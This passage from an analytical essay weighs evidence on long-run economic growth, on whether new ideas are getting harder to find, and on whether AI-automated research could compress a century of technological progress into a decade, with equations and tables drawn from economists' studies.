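Roodman also checked whether the model could have predicted each point in its data from the points before it. If the model were right, output should have been above and below its median forecasts in no particular order. But output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than in at least 90% of the simulations, and all four points since 1990 were low. He concludes that growth in the 19th century broke with the past, which a single smooth curve does not allow for.

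In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998), the economist Robin Hanson describes the history of world output as three exponential modes: hunting, farming and industry. The economy doubled about every 250,000 years under hunting, every 900 years under farming, and every 15 years under industry. In his account, growth is steady within each mode, and nearly all the acceleration happens when a faster mode takes over.

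Hanson (2000) found that each growth mode was roughly a hundred times as fast as the one before. Another hundredfold jump would cut the economy's doubling time from 15 years to about eight weeks. Hanson (1998) had earlier suggested in *Long-Run Growth Trends* that the economy might enter a faster mode within about 50 years and then double every one month to four years. The range is wide because there are only two earlier transitions to generalise from.

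Early data are too poor to settle whether growth accelerated smoothly or in jumps. Population estimates for dates before about 200 BC rest on archaeology and anthropology. Roodman quotes the compilers of one widely used series jokingly admitting that they sometimes made numbers up.

Estimates of early output are weaker still. Roodman's figure for 10,000 BC is four million people multiplied by an assumed subsistence income of $400 each. Hanson used a series from DeLong (1998), who filled a long gap in the income data by inferring income from population growth, based on how the two were related between about 1850 and 1950. For most of history, the output studies rely on much the same population estimates as Kremer, so they do not independently confirm his result.

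Kremer replies that random errors should hide his pattern rather than create it. If historians underestimate the population at some date, a small population will appear to grow faster afterwards than it did. He adds that the compilers seem to have thought that population jumped after great inventions and then levelled off, so any bias they had would also work against his finding.

That is a fair defence of the overall trend. Population growth averaged less than 0.001% a year before farming and about 0.07% between AD 1 and 1600, and errors in the data are unlikely to explain such a large difference. But the trend within the farming era is much less clear. In Kremer's table, population more than tripled in the thousand years before AD 1, then grew by only a little over half in the thousand years after. He attributes such slowdowns to disasters, including the decline of Rome and later the Black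 Death and the Mongol conquests, but they fit at least as well with a farming economy that had no steady tendency to accelerate.

Holden Karnofsky's *A Note on Historical Economic Growth* (Cold Takes) treats it as undisputed that growth has been far faster since the Industrial Revolution than before, but leaves open whether it accelerated continuously or entered a new mode. Continuous acceleration implies that growth should be speeding up now, which it isn't. If growth instead happens in separate modes, it can stay steady for long periods and then jump at a time nobody can predict from the trend.

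### Why the acceleration stopped, and how AI might restart it

Kremer's fuller model explains why population growth stopped speeding up. Families can grow only so fast, and once technology outpaces population, incomes rise. At high incomes, people have fewer children. Extra output then no longer produces extra people, and the feedback loop ends. World population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had halved by the time Roodman wrote.

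After that point, population is also a poor measure of technology, so its slower growth does not prove that technology has slowed. But economic growth has not accelerated either. Tom Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (Coefficient Giving, 2021) describes it as roughly constant since 1900.

This is also a problem for Kurzweil's mechanism if better tools are supposed to speed up progress without more people. Kremer considered a model of that kind, in which population has no effect on invention. The model matches the history of population only if the growth rate of technology rises about eightfold each time technology doubles. By his estimate, technology roughly doubled in the decades after the Second World War, but its growth rate did not rise eightfold.

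Davidson thinks advanced AI could restore the feedback loop between output and the number of workers. People can't turn extra output into many more human workers, but they can turn it into more computers. If AI systems can do nearly all the work that people do, more output pays for more AI systems, which produce still more output. Many standard growth models then predict explosive growth, which Davidson defines as more than 30% a year, enough to double the economy in under three years.

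Critics reply that this prediction is very sensitive to one parameter. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* points out that in the simplest of these models, output depends on capital raised to some power. If that power is even slightly below one, diminishing returns eventually slow growth, but if it is slightly above one, output rises ever faster toward infinity. These two cases correspond to a negative and a positive *b* in the equation above.

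Whether *b* is slightly above or below zero matters less over a century than in the very long run. Suppose the economy's next doubling takes 20 years. After 100 years, the economy will be 21 times as large if *b* is −0.1, 32 times as large if *b* is zero, and 59 times as large if *b* is 0.1. These sizes differ widely, but all are finite. An explosion within a few decades would require *b* to be well above zero. The value of *b* depends partly on how much harder new ideas become to find as technology advances.

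## The case that new ideas are getting harder to find

Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years. Keeping up that pace took 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971, according to both the 2017 and 2020 versions of *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* by Bloom, Jones and colleagues. They found much the same in farming, medicine and the American economy as a whole. They argue that where progress has stayed exponential, it has done so only because people have put ever more effort into it.

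An exponential curve alone can't show whether new ideas are getting harder to find. Two technologies can both double in performance every decade, even if one needs a hundred researchers throughout and the other needs twice as many each decade. But the second will slow down once it can't find enough new researchers.

### An equation for new ideas

Economists describe the link between effort and progress with an idea production function, an equation that gives the rate of technological advance from research effort and the level of technology already reached. A common form is

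d*A*/d*t* = *θ* *R*^*λ* *A*^(1−*β*)

where *A* is the level of technology, *R* is research effort, and *θ* is a constant. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the percentage growth rate of technology,

*g* = *θ* *R*^*λ* *A*^(−*β*)

The exponent *λ* (lambda) measures how much growth increases when more people do research at the same time. If *λ* is 1, twice as many researchers produce twice the growth. If it is below 1, they produce less than that, because some duplicate each other's work or are less able than those already hired. With a *λ* of 3/4, doubling the number of researchers raises growth by 68%.

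The exponent *β* (beta) describes how much harder research becomes as technology advances. People tend to find the easy ideas first, and later researchers have more to learn before they can contribute. Bloom and colleagues cite work by the economist Benjamin Jones, who found that inventors are now older when they first patent something and that research teams have grown.

If *β* is zero, ideas don't get harder to find, and a fixed number of researchers can keep technology growing by the same percentage every year. If *β* is 1, those researchers add the same amount each year, so technology grows in a straight line. If *β* is above 1, the amount they add shrinks each year.

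For growth to stay steady, *R*^*λ* must rise as fast as *A*^*β*. If effort grows at rate *n*, the first of these grows at *λn* and the second at *βg*. Setting them equal gives

*g* = *λn*/*β*

If *λ* is 1 and *β* is 2 (values invented for illustration), research effort that grows 4% a year keeps technology growing 2% a year. If *β* is above zero and research effort doesn't grow, technology can't sustain any positive growth rate.

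Paul Romer's 1990 growth model has a *λ* of 1 and a *β* of zero, so a country that doubles its number of researchers doubles its growth rate permanently. Charles Jones objected in 1995 that research effort had risen enormously while growth had not, and he proposed a model with *β* above zero. Several economists then defended Romer's assumption by pointing out that a larger economy makes more products. If researchers spread out over those products, the number working on each one might stay the same, and so might their productivity. Bloom and colleagues, including Jones, tested this defence by studying individual products.

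### Chips, crops and medicine

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" defines research productivity as percentage growth divided by research effort. It measures effort by dividing spending on research and development (R&D) by the average earnings of American men with at least four years of college. This gives the number of graduates the money could have hired, even if some of it went on equipment. If firms hire less able people for lower pay, those people also count for less.

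They assume a *λ* of 1, partly because this use of wages already allows for declining talent, and partly because economists don't agree on a better value. Kremer considered values above 1, since researchers can help one another. A lower *λ* would shrink the measured decline in productivity, but they calculate that even halving the growth in effort, which they regard as extreme, would not change the overall pattern.

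For chips, Bloom and colleagues added up the R&D of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 firms that make the equipment. Chip density kept growing at about 35% a year while research effort rose 18-fold, so research productivity must have fallen 18-fold, or by 6.8% a year. The size of the fall depends on which research is counted. Only 8% of Intel's patents were for semiconductors by 2010, down from 75% in 1970. Effort rose eightfold when they counted firms' R&D only in proportion to their semiconductor patents, and 26-fold under a broader count.

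Results for crops were more varied. American yields of maize, soybeans, cotton and wheat roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015, growing at about 1.5% a year. From 1969 to 2009, research effort on better seeds rose 23-fold for maize and sixfold for wheat, but yields did not grow any faster. Research productivity fell 52-fold for maize and 12-fold for wheat. The declines are smaller if research on pesticides and herbicides is included. On that broader count, research productivity for cotton rose, the only increase in the paper's summary of results.

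One measure of progress in medicine is the number of new drugs that American regulators approve each year. That number showed little trend from 1970, although drug companies' research effort rose ninefold. Approvals per unit of effort fell to about one-eleventh of their 1970 level by 2007, then recovered to about one-fifth by 2014. The recovery was partly due to a high number of approvals in 2014, so the size of the decline depends on the year in which the comparison ends.

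Because a count of drugs gives each one equal weight, Bloom and colleagues also estimated the years of life saved as death rates from cancer and heart disease fell, and compared these with the number of papers published on each disease. For each published clinical trial on cancer, more than eight years of life were saved per 100,000 people in 1985, but just over one year in 2006. Productivity in cancer research had risen between 1975 and the mid-1980s, however, so ideas in a field may become easier to find before they become harder to find.

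This comparison uses the number of papers as a measure of effort, not results, which is another reason not to treat growth in that number as growth in knowledge.

### Firms and the whole economy

These cases might be unrepresentative, so Bloom and colleagues also looked at American firms listed on the stock market. They took growth in a firm's sales, market value, employment or sales per worker as a sign of new ideas. Averaged over their samples, research productivity fell by about 9% a year. This is their weakest evidence, because sales rise and fall for many reasons other than research. Firms also often join the stock market while they are growing fast and slow down as they age, which would look like falling research productivity even if ideas were no harder to find.

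According to Bloom and colleagues, research productivity for the economy as a whole fell 41-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s. Research effort rose 23-fold over that time, or 4.3% a year, while growth in total factor productivity (TFP) slowed somewhat. If new fields, such as electricity after steam power and later chips, had made up for research getting harder in old ones, research productivity would have held steady. Bloom and colleagues conclude that the United States has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growth constant.

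The table gives some of their results. They calculated *β* by dividing the yearly fall in research productivity by the yearly growth in technology, with *λ* set to 1. They did not calculate it for new drugs, which they measured by number rather than percentage growth.

| Area | Period | Yearly change in research productivity | Years to halve | *β* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American economy (TFP) | 1930–2015 | −5.3% | 13 | 3.4 |
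| Transistors on a chip | 1971–2014 | −6.8% | 10 | 0.2 |
| Maize, seed research only | 1969–2009 | −9.9% | 7 | 7.2 |
| Wheat, seed research only | 1969–2009 | −6.1% | 11 | 6.8 |
| Cotton, including crop protection | 1969–2009 | +1.3% | Did not fall | −0.9 |
| New drugs | 1970–2015 | −3.5% | 20 | Not calculated |
| Listed firms, by sales | Three decades | −11.1% | 6 | 1.1 |

Research productivity fell faster for chips than for the economy as a whole, even though *β* is far lower for chips. Each time chip density doubles, the growth rate that the same number of researchers can sustain falls to about 87% of what it was, compared with about a tenth each time the economy's TFP doubles. Productivity fell faster in chip research because the industry added researchers fast enough to double chip density more than twenty times, while TFP has doubled fewer than two times since the 1930s.

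The values of *β* are not strictly comparable, though, because they depend on the unit. The number of transistors in a square millimetre grows twice as fast as the number along a one-millimetre line. Using the number along a line would make *β* 0.4, even though the chips and the research would be the same. The low value for chips suggests that research can keep driving a technology through many doublings, but doubling chip density is a very different achievement from doubling TFP.

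### What counts as one idea

DeLong (2017), in *Must-Read*, objects that a doubling today is a much larger step than a doubling in 1970. After 25 doublings, chips were about 32 million times as dense as they had been in the early 1970s. The next doubling would add another 32 million times the original density, while the first had added only one. DeLong doesn't find it surprising that the larger step takes 25 times as many researchers. (That was the figure in an early draft by Bloom and colleagues, before it became 18.)

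Guzey, Rischel and colleagues (2021), in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, calculate how much the result depends on the definition of an idea. Research productivity fell 18-fold if each idea raises the number of transistors by a fixed percentage, but rose about 64,000-fold if each idea adds a fixed number of transistors. The growth in transistors is the same in both cases, so we can't tell from the curve alone which definition is right.

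Bloom and colleagues largely concede the point. They call their definition convenient and say that a more accurate title might ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. That is the right question for anyone who wants to know whether a trend will last. If it takes 18 times as many researchers to keep doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years, that pace will end when the number of researchers stops growing, however many transistors each one adds.

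Guzey and colleagues also accuse them of switching definitions of progress. Bloom and colleagues measured progress against disease in years of life gained, because life expectancy has risen linearly. But they measured crop yields in percentages, even though those have also risen linearly. According to Guzey and colleagues, American TFP has grown linearly since 1950 as well, which agrees with Philippon. Of the main series in Bloom and colleagues' study, only the number of transistors grew exponentially.

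This criticism of the method is fair, but the straight lines strengthen the main conclusion. If TFP rises by the same amount each year while research effort grows by 4.3% a year, each researcher's contribution halves about every 16 years, even when measured as an amount rather than a percentage. The same is true of maize, where seed research has grown 23-fold but adds no more bushels per acre each year than it did before. Measuring amounts instead of percentages turns a fall in research productivity into a rise for chips, but not for TFP or maize.

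Guzey and colleagues do get a slight rise for medicine, but only by assuming that each extra year of life takes more ideas than the last. That is close to what Bloom and colleagues mean by progress getting harder.

In their reply, which Guzey and colleagues printed with the essay, they make a similar argument. They say that ideas have no natural unit, and that if even linear growth takes exponentially rising effort, exponential growth must be getting harder to achieve.

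### Why a straight line and an exponential are hard to separate

Philippon's claim that TFP grows linearly seems to conflict with the idea production function, which allows steady exponential growth as long as research effort grows exponentially. But so far, linear and exponential growth would have been almost impossible to tell apart.

Suppose that *λ* is 1, *β* is 3.4 and research effort grows at 4.3% a year, as in the figures for the American economy. Suppose also that TFP starts at 1 and initially grows at 2.5% a year, Philippon's figure for 1947. Under the equation, growth then slows towards *λn*/*β*, or about 1.3% a year. After 40 years, TFP reaches 1.97, compared with 2 on Philippon's line. After 80 years, in 2027, it reaches 3.3, only about 11% above the 3 on Philippon's line.

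Bloom and colleagues estimated *β* from much the same history, so the early agreement is not evidence for the equation. The two forecasts diverge from here. The equation predicts that growth will settle at about 1.3% a year if research effort keeps growing at the same pace. On Philippon's line, growth will fall to about 0.8% a year by 2027 and keep falling even if research effort rises exponentially, which makes his result the more pessimistic one.

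### Whether TFP measures ideas at all

Guzey and colleagues also object more broadly to the figures for the whole economy, arguing that TFP is a terrible measure of innovation. American TFP fell by about 2% between 1973 and 1982, but over the same years the number of transistors on a chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000, crop yields rose by 16%, and life expectancy rose by 2.6 years. Italy's TFP was 5% lower in 2019 than in 1970, although its output per person had doubled and its technology had clearly not got worse.

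They give several reasons for the mismatch. TFP falls in recessions and when capital and workers end up in the wrong firms. It also misses most of the value of free products. People who stopped buying encyclopaedias and started using Wikipedia got a far larger reference work for free, but the switch lowered measured output.

These examples show that TFP is unreliable over a decade or for a single country, but they don't make it plausible that research productivity has been constant. If it had been, the growth rate of technology would have risen 23-fold since the 1930s, as research effort did. Even if that rate had started at only 1.5% a year, it would now be about 35%, and the official figures would have to be missing nearly all of it. Free online services can't explain the early part of the decline, because by Bloom and colleagues' figures, research productivity fell nearly fivefold between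 the 1960s and the 1980s, before the web existed.

For chips, where output is easy to count, Guzey and colleagues question the measure of effort instead. They start from the eightfold rise in semiconductor research and halve it to allow for work on other uses of semiconductors, such as solar cells and sensors. They then divide it by four, assuming the most talented people left for software, and halve it again because old, bureaucratic firms get less out of their researchers. By these numbers, research effort fell by half, and ideas for better chips became twice as easy to find.

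They intend this as a test of robustness, not an estimate, and they call it extremely unlikely that the number of researchers needed for a doubling really stayed constant. The talent adjustment does expose a weakness in the original method, which assumes that pay reflects ability. Steve Wozniak, who later co-founded Apple, earned about $25,000 a year as an engineer in 1976. That was about 22% more than the male graduate average of $20,516, which probably understates how much better he was than the average graduate at designing computers.

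Unlike the other adjustments, the one for bureaucracy treats the fall in research productivity as real and explains it by something other than scarce ideas. The cause matters for forecasts. If firms have simply run short of talented people, equally talented new researchers would restore the old productivity, but if the easy ideas are gone, new researchers will find the remaining ones just as hard.

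### Patents that don't become growth

Bloom and colleagues infer the number of ideas from growth. In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) instead use patents to count ideas. They matched American patents to census records for every private firm with employees from 1977 to 2021, so they could test separately whether research still produces patents and whether patents still lead to growth.

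Fort and colleagues also find that R&D spending has tripled since 1977 after adjusting for inflation, while growth in sales per worker has stayed roughly flat. But the number of patents per dollar of R&D rose between 1977 and 2017 across all firms in their data. It fell among listed firms, and they suggest that studies limited to such firms miss a growing share of invention. Measures that give more weight to widely cited or breakthrough patents rose both for listed firms and for all firms together.

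They also compared each firm with itself over time. In the late 1970s, a firm that increased its R&D by 10% tended to produce about 2.6% more patents. By the 2010s, the same increase went with about 4.8% more. Both figures are well below 10%, so a firm that doubles its R&D still gets much less than double the patents, but the gain is larger than it used to be.

The link between patents and growth did not weaken either. Between 1977 and 1982, sales per worker grew 1.2 percentage points faster at firms whose stock of patents grew 10 points faster. Between 2012 and 2017, the difference was 3.7 points. The part of growth that patents did not explain rose until the early 1990s and then declined. Fort and colleagues can't say exactly why it declined, but they suggest that firms may benefit less from other firms' ideas than they once did, perhaps because large companies keep competitors out.

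*The Rising Returns to R&D* (Ando, Bessen and Wang, 2025) similarly finds that in American manufacturing, the return on an additional dollar of R&D rose sharply from 1976 to 2018. Neither result shows that research has become more productive for the economy as a whole, because a firm can also profit from an invention by taking customers from its rivals.

Using patents to measure ideas again raises the question of what counts as one idea. Suppose ten researchers produce ten patents a year. When the world has 100 patents, they add 10% to the stock, and when it has 1,000, they add 1%. Patents per researcher haven't changed, but percentage growth per researcher has fallen tenfold, which is what the idea production function gives when *β* is 1. So exponential growth can get harder to achieve even if the number of patents per dollar is steady or rising. Fort and colleagues acknowledge that their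 estimates predict more patents each year, but not necessarily a higher growth rate of patents.

Fort and colleagues have a better reply in their national figures. Over the period they studied, the total stock of American patents grew at an increasing percentage rate, though with large swings. If patents measured ideas well, ideas would not be getting scarcer even in Bloom and colleagues' sense. But firms may patent smaller advances than they used to, or patent them for legal reasons. Fort and colleagues answer that such a decline in quality should have weakened the link between patents and growth. This is reasonable, but the link is only a correlation, and a firm that is doing well for other reasons may also file more patents.

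Fort and colleagues also object that *β* has a different value for each industry and period, so economists can always choose one that fits. This is a good reason to distrust long forecasts from the equation, including those below. But it doesn't cast doubt on the 18-fold rise in chip research, which comes from spending records and a count of transistors.

If Fort and colleagues are right, slow productivity growth is poor evidence that discovery has slowed. Inventions could be arriving as fast as ever while something prevents them from raising output.

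### If research effort stops growing

Both sides accept that research effort has grown several times over while the growth rate has not. Guzey and colleagues, who are among the most hostile critics, doubt that anyone believes doubling research effort would double economic growth. They quote Romer saying in 2018 that Jones was right to think that something offsets the rising number of researchers. The two sides disagree about what that something is.

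If *β* is above zero and research effort stays fixed, the idea production function gives

*A* = *A*₀(1 + *βg*₀*t*)^(1/*β*)

where *g*₀ is the growth rate at the moment effort stops rising. Technology never stops advancing, but its percentage growth rate halves after 1/(*βg*₀) years. For the American economy, with growth of 1.5% a year and a *β* of 3.4, that takes about 20 years. After 50 years, technology would be 1.45 times its starting level, compared with 2.1 times if growth had stayed at 1.5%.

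For chips, the same formula gives an idea of how much the extra researchers achieved. If research effort had stayed at its 1971 level, transistor density would have risen about a thousandfold by 2014. With 18 times the effort by the end, it rose more than three-million-fold. (This assumes that *λ* is 1 and that *β* would have been the same.)

Growth in research effort is more likely to slow than to stop. The share of a country's people who do research can rise for a long time, but not forever. Once it stops rising, the number of researchers can grow only as fast as the population. With population growth of 1% a year and a *β* of 3.4, technology would grow at about 0.3% a year and take more than two centuries to double. Bloom and colleagues think slower growth in research may already have contributed to the worldwide slowdown in productivity growth. The rest of the world could delay the slowdown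 in research growth by training more of its people as researchers.

A sudden increase in research effort would speed up progress, but less than proportionally. Suppose research effort in the American economy jumped tenfold and then went on growing at 4.3% a year. With the same values of *λ* and *β*, the first decade would bring about 43 years' worth of progress at the old steady rate, whereas a proportional speedup would bring 100. In the long run, technology would be about twice as advanced as it would otherwise have been, and would grow at the same rate as before. If *λ* is below 1, the gain would be smaller.

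The outcome is different if better technology itself increases research effort. If effort rises in proportion to technology, the growth rate is proportional to *A*^(*λ*−*β*), so the constant *b*, whose sign separates slowing growth from explosive growth, equals *λ* − *β*. If *λ* is 1, the economy's *β* of 3.4 gives a *b* of −2.4, and growth slows. The *β* of 0.2 for chips gives a *b* of 0.8, and growth is superexponential, but only if research effort rises as fast as transistor density, as it might if chips did the research.

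## The case that AI will fit a century of discovery into a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) think it more likely than not that AI will produce a century's worth of technological progress in ten years. The ten years would begin soon after AI matches human researchers, whenever that happens. They accept that new ideas are getting harder to find, but expect AI to increase research effort much faster than the difficulty grows.

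"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" illustrates such a decade by speeding up the events of 1925 to 2025 tenfold. In that scenario, scientists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926 and test an atomic bomb about 200 days later. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum.

### How fast research effort would grow

The argument starts from the difference between the growth rates of human and AI research effort. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year, so it doubles roughly every 18 years. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that AI research effort grows at least 25-fold a year. They measure it by the number of people working remotely who would contribute as much to research.

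That figure is the product of two others. The computing power available for running AI models grows about 2.5-fold a year, and the cost of running a model of a given ability falls about tenfold a year, so the same computers can run ten times as many copies. In late 2022, OpenAI charged $20 per million tokens (words or fragments of words) for GPT-3.5. Less than three years later, a better model cost about four cents per million, a 500-fold fall.

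Growth this fast makes little difference to total research effort while AI does only a small share of it. If AI does 1% as much research as people do, a 25-fold increase over the next year raises the total by only 28%. If AI does as much as people do, the same increase raises the total 13-fold. From then on, total research effort grows at nearly the same rate as AI's.

MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI will probably match human researchers within two decades, and perhaps well within one. Part of their evidence was that the length of tasks AI could complete had been doubling about every seven months. METR's later figures show faster growth since 2024.

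Their argument also requires AI research effort to keep growing for ten years after AI matches people. The table gives their estimates of recent growth and two scenarios for that decade.

| Component | Recent growth per year | Conservative scenario, ten years | Aggressive scenario, ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power for training | 4.5-fold | No growth | 1,000-fold |
| Efficiency of training algorithms | 3-fold | 10,000-fold | 10-million-fold |
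| Computing power for running models | 2.5-fold | 1,000-fold | 10,000-fold |
| AI research effort | At least 25-fold | 10-million-fold | 100-trillion-fold |

In the conservative scenario, a shortage of electricity has stopped training runs from growing, and other progress is slower than today. AI research effort still grows about fivefold a year. (A later passage puts the conservative total at ten billion, but their table and the rest of their calculation use ten million.)

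The conservative total depends heavily on MacAskill and Moorhouse's assumption that a 10,000-fold gain in training efficiency lets the same computers run 10,000 times as many AI researchers. One of their footnotes gives a reason to doubt this. If developers make a model smaller so that it takes less computing power to run, they also need less data to train it, and both changes reduce the computing power needed for training. A fourfold gain in training efficiency would then come with only a twofold gain in the efficiency of running the model. By the same relationship, a 10,000-fold gain in training efficiency would let the same computers run only 100 times as many AI researchers, and total AI research effort would rise 100,000-fold instead of ten-million-fold.

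The 500-fold fall in price fits their more favourable conversion better, but it isn't conclusive, because a price can also fall when companies accept lower profits.

### How much effort a century takes

MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that research effort must rise at least 600-fold over ten years to produce a century of progress. We can check this with the idea production function, in which technology *A* grows at the rate *θ* *R*^*λ* *A*^(−*β*). Here *R* is research effort, *λ* measures how much extra researchers add when they work at the same time, and *β* measures how much harder ideas get to find. Multiplying both sides by *βA*^*β* gives

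d(*A*^*β*)/d*t* = *βθ* *R*^*λ*

so the speed at which *A*^*β* rises depends only on research effort.

Suppose that research effort has long been growing at rate *n*, so that technology is growing steadily at *λn*/*β*. From now on, effort grows at a faster rate, *x*. Adding up the gains over *t* years gives

(*A*/*A*₀)^*β* = 1 + (*n*/*x*)(e^(*λxt*) − 1)

A century at the old rate would have multiplied *A*^*β* by e^(100*λn*). To fit that century into a decade, the right-hand side of the equation must reach that value when *t* is 10.

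The value of *β* no longer appears. The faster ideas get harder to find, the less an AI-driven decade produces, but the ordinary century it has to match also produces less. So if growth was steady to begin with, economists who disagree about *β* should still agree on how much effort it takes to fit a century of discovery into a decade.

If *n* is 4% and *λ* is 1, the right-hand side must reach e⁴, or about 55. That requires an *x* of about 0.68, which means research effort nearly doubles every year and grows about 900-fold over the decade.

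Fitting a century of progress into a decade takes far more than ten times the effort, because ideas get harder to find as technology advances. By the end of the decade, just keeping up the ordinary pace would take 55 times the original effort. Progress also starts slowly, with only about 25 years' worth in the first five years. The last five must therefore bring 75 years' worth, and by the end technology must be advancing at about 17 times the ordinary pace. The effort required at that point is 55 times 17, or roughly 900 times the original.

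The required effort is much more sensitive to *λ*. The table shows the effort required at four values of *λ*, and the progress that the conservative ten-million-fold rise would produce at each.

| *λ* | Rise in effort needed for a century in a decade | Growth in effort per year | Progress from a ten-million-fold rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900-fold | 2.0-fold | 310 years |
| 0.75 | 2,700-fold | 2.2-fold | 280 years |
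| 0.5 | 27,000-fold | 2.8-fold | 220 years |
| 0.25 | 32-million-fold | 5.6-fold | 86 years |

MacAskill and Moorhouse use a *λ* of 0.75, for which the formula requires effort to rise 2,700-fold. Their figure is 600-fold because they assume that effort jumps 21.5-fold on the first day, which immediately makes technology advance ten times as fast. Effort then grows by 40% a year to maintain that pace. They acknowledge that a smooth rise would require somewhat more, and at one point use 1,000-fold.

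This correction barely weakens their argument, because the conservative scenario exceeds even the 27,000-fold requirement by a factor of nearly 400. They say this scenario would produce more than three centuries of progress, close to the 280 years in the table. It falls short of a century only if *λ* is below about 0.27.

Nobody has measured *λ* well, but MacAskill and Moorhouse cite some evidence that it is above 0.5. They add that it may be closer to 1 for AI than for people, because the thousandth copy of an AI system is as capable as the first, while new recruits may be less capable than the people already hired.

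### When the margin gets smaller

So far, the calculation has counted only the thinking that research requires. Scientists also need equipment, materials and people to handle them, and some experiments take a long time however many researchers there are. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for this by raising the requirement tenfold, from about 1,000 to 10,000. They argue that AI researchers could make up for much of the shortage by designing better experiments, reusing old data and running simulations.

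They support the tenfold allowance with a simple model. About 70% of American R&D spending goes on labour, so in the model research effort depends on thought raised to the power 0.7 and on physical inputs raised to the power 0.3. If physical inputs don't grow at all and *λ* is 0.75, a smooth path to a century of discovery in a decade requires AI's contribution to rise about 80,000-fold. That is eight times the increase they allow for, but less than a hundredth of the conservative figure of ten million.

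The margin is much smaller if the less favourable conversion from training to running costs is also right. A 100,000-fold rise in AI research effort, with physical inputs fixed, would then produce about 103 years of progress in the decade if *λ* is 0.75, and about 66 years if it is 0.5. Each of these assumptions is reasonable, and together they remove nearly all of the margin.

The model also favors rapid progress by assuming that enough extra thought can always make up for missing equipment. People who expect experiments to hold research back deny this.

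Another objection is that *λ* may fall as the number of researchers rises. Researchers would presumably start with the tasks that are easiest to divide among them, so a growing share of the remaining work would have to be done in sequence. A fixed *λ* would mean that every doubling of effort raises the pace of progress by the same percentage, even with billions of researchers already at work.

MacAskill and Moorhouse credit the economist Phil Trammell with a way to model this, in which each doubling of effort adds the same amount to the growth rate. A ten-million-fold rise in effort would raise technological growth from 1.5% to 19.6% a year, above the 15% or so needed to fit a century of progress into a decade. But they concede that the case is no longer clear, especially since this version leaves out the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

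Even that comparison is too favourable, because growth reaches 19.6% only at the end of the decade. If effort rises steadily to that point, growth averages about 10.6% a year, and the decade brings roughly 70 years of progress. That would still be an enormous change, but getting a full century of progress depends on a value of *λ* that economists estimated from modest increases in the number of human researchers, and that value may not hold for a ten-million-fold increase.

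### The software feedback loop

AI could also speed up its own improvement. If AI systems take over AI research, they could write better software, which would make them better researchers even without more chips. MacAskill and Moorhouse call this a software feedback loop. They include it in the aggressive scenario but not in the conservative one, so their case for a century in a decade does not depend on it.

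Whether such a loop accelerates depends on how much each improvement contributes to the next. Suppose the first AI researchers build successors that perform twice as well, but those successors manage only a 1.5-fold gain. Progress would jump and then die away. It stays fast only if each doubling of research input at least doubles the software's performance, over many doublings.

Most technologies fail this test. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of the Xerox 914, the first successful office photocopier. It presumably saved time for the Xerox engineers designing the next photocopier, but far too little to set off a chain of ever-faster improvements.

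In the idea production function, doubling research effort eventually multiplies the level of technology by 2^(*λ*/*β*). The condition is therefore that *λ*/*β*, known as the return to research, is at least 1, or equivalently that *λ* − *β* is not negative. With *λ* set to 1, Bloom and colleagues' figures imply a return of about 0.3 for the American economy and 5 for transistors. For software, MacAskill and Moorhouse cite estimates that are generally above 1. They give an AI-driven loop a roughly even chance of accelerating.

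In September 2026, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues warned in *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* that fully automating AI research could compress years of AI progress into months or less. They point out that only thousands of people work on the most advanced AI, and that copies of AI systems could add the equivalent of millions more. Hinton and Bengio are pioneers of modern AI, and their co-authors include Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of its rival Anthropic.

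Dong Jing (董静) reports in *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文* that Hinton's paper on recursive self-improvement cites central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for the return to research in three areas of AI. If AI research were fully automated and returns stayed that high, the pace of AI progress could rise tenfold in about a year and a half.

These returns may be too high to use here. They come from a period when researchers had more computing power every year to test their ideas, so some of the apparent return to research may be a return to computing power. InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026) reports that Hinton and colleagues also say limited hardware, diminishing returns and the difficulty of full automation could slow or prevent an intelligence explosion.

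### Whether AI's improvement already sustains itself

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, try to measure how strong the feedback is today, while people still do much of the research. They ask whether AI progress would accelerate if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power stopped growing. It would do so only if a 1% gain in the efficiency of AI algorithms led to further gains of more than 1%.

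They break this feedback into three steps. The first is how much a gain in efficiency improves AI's abilities. From past models, they estimate that a 1% gain adds about 0.065 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The second step, which is the hardest to measure, is how much a higher score increases research effort. The third is how much extra research effort improves algorithms. They assume that 1% more effort eventually makes algorithms 1% more efficient, because research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year.

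The feedback is therefore strong enough only if a one-point rise in the index increases research effort by about 15%, since 0.065 times 15% is roughly 1%.

To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues compare two of Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, AI was not clearly making engineers more productive. Anthropic's staff have since reported that AI makes them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9% per point, well below the required 15%. Cunningham and colleagues think fourfold is very likely an overestimate. With a twofold gain, the top of the range in a METR survey of technical workers, the figure would be just over 4%.

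The 15% threshold depends on an uncertain estimate of how fast algorithms improve. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, but they also list an estimate of ten times. With that estimate and the same growth in research effort, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%. A gain of 9% per point would then exceed the threshold, but a gain of 4% would not.

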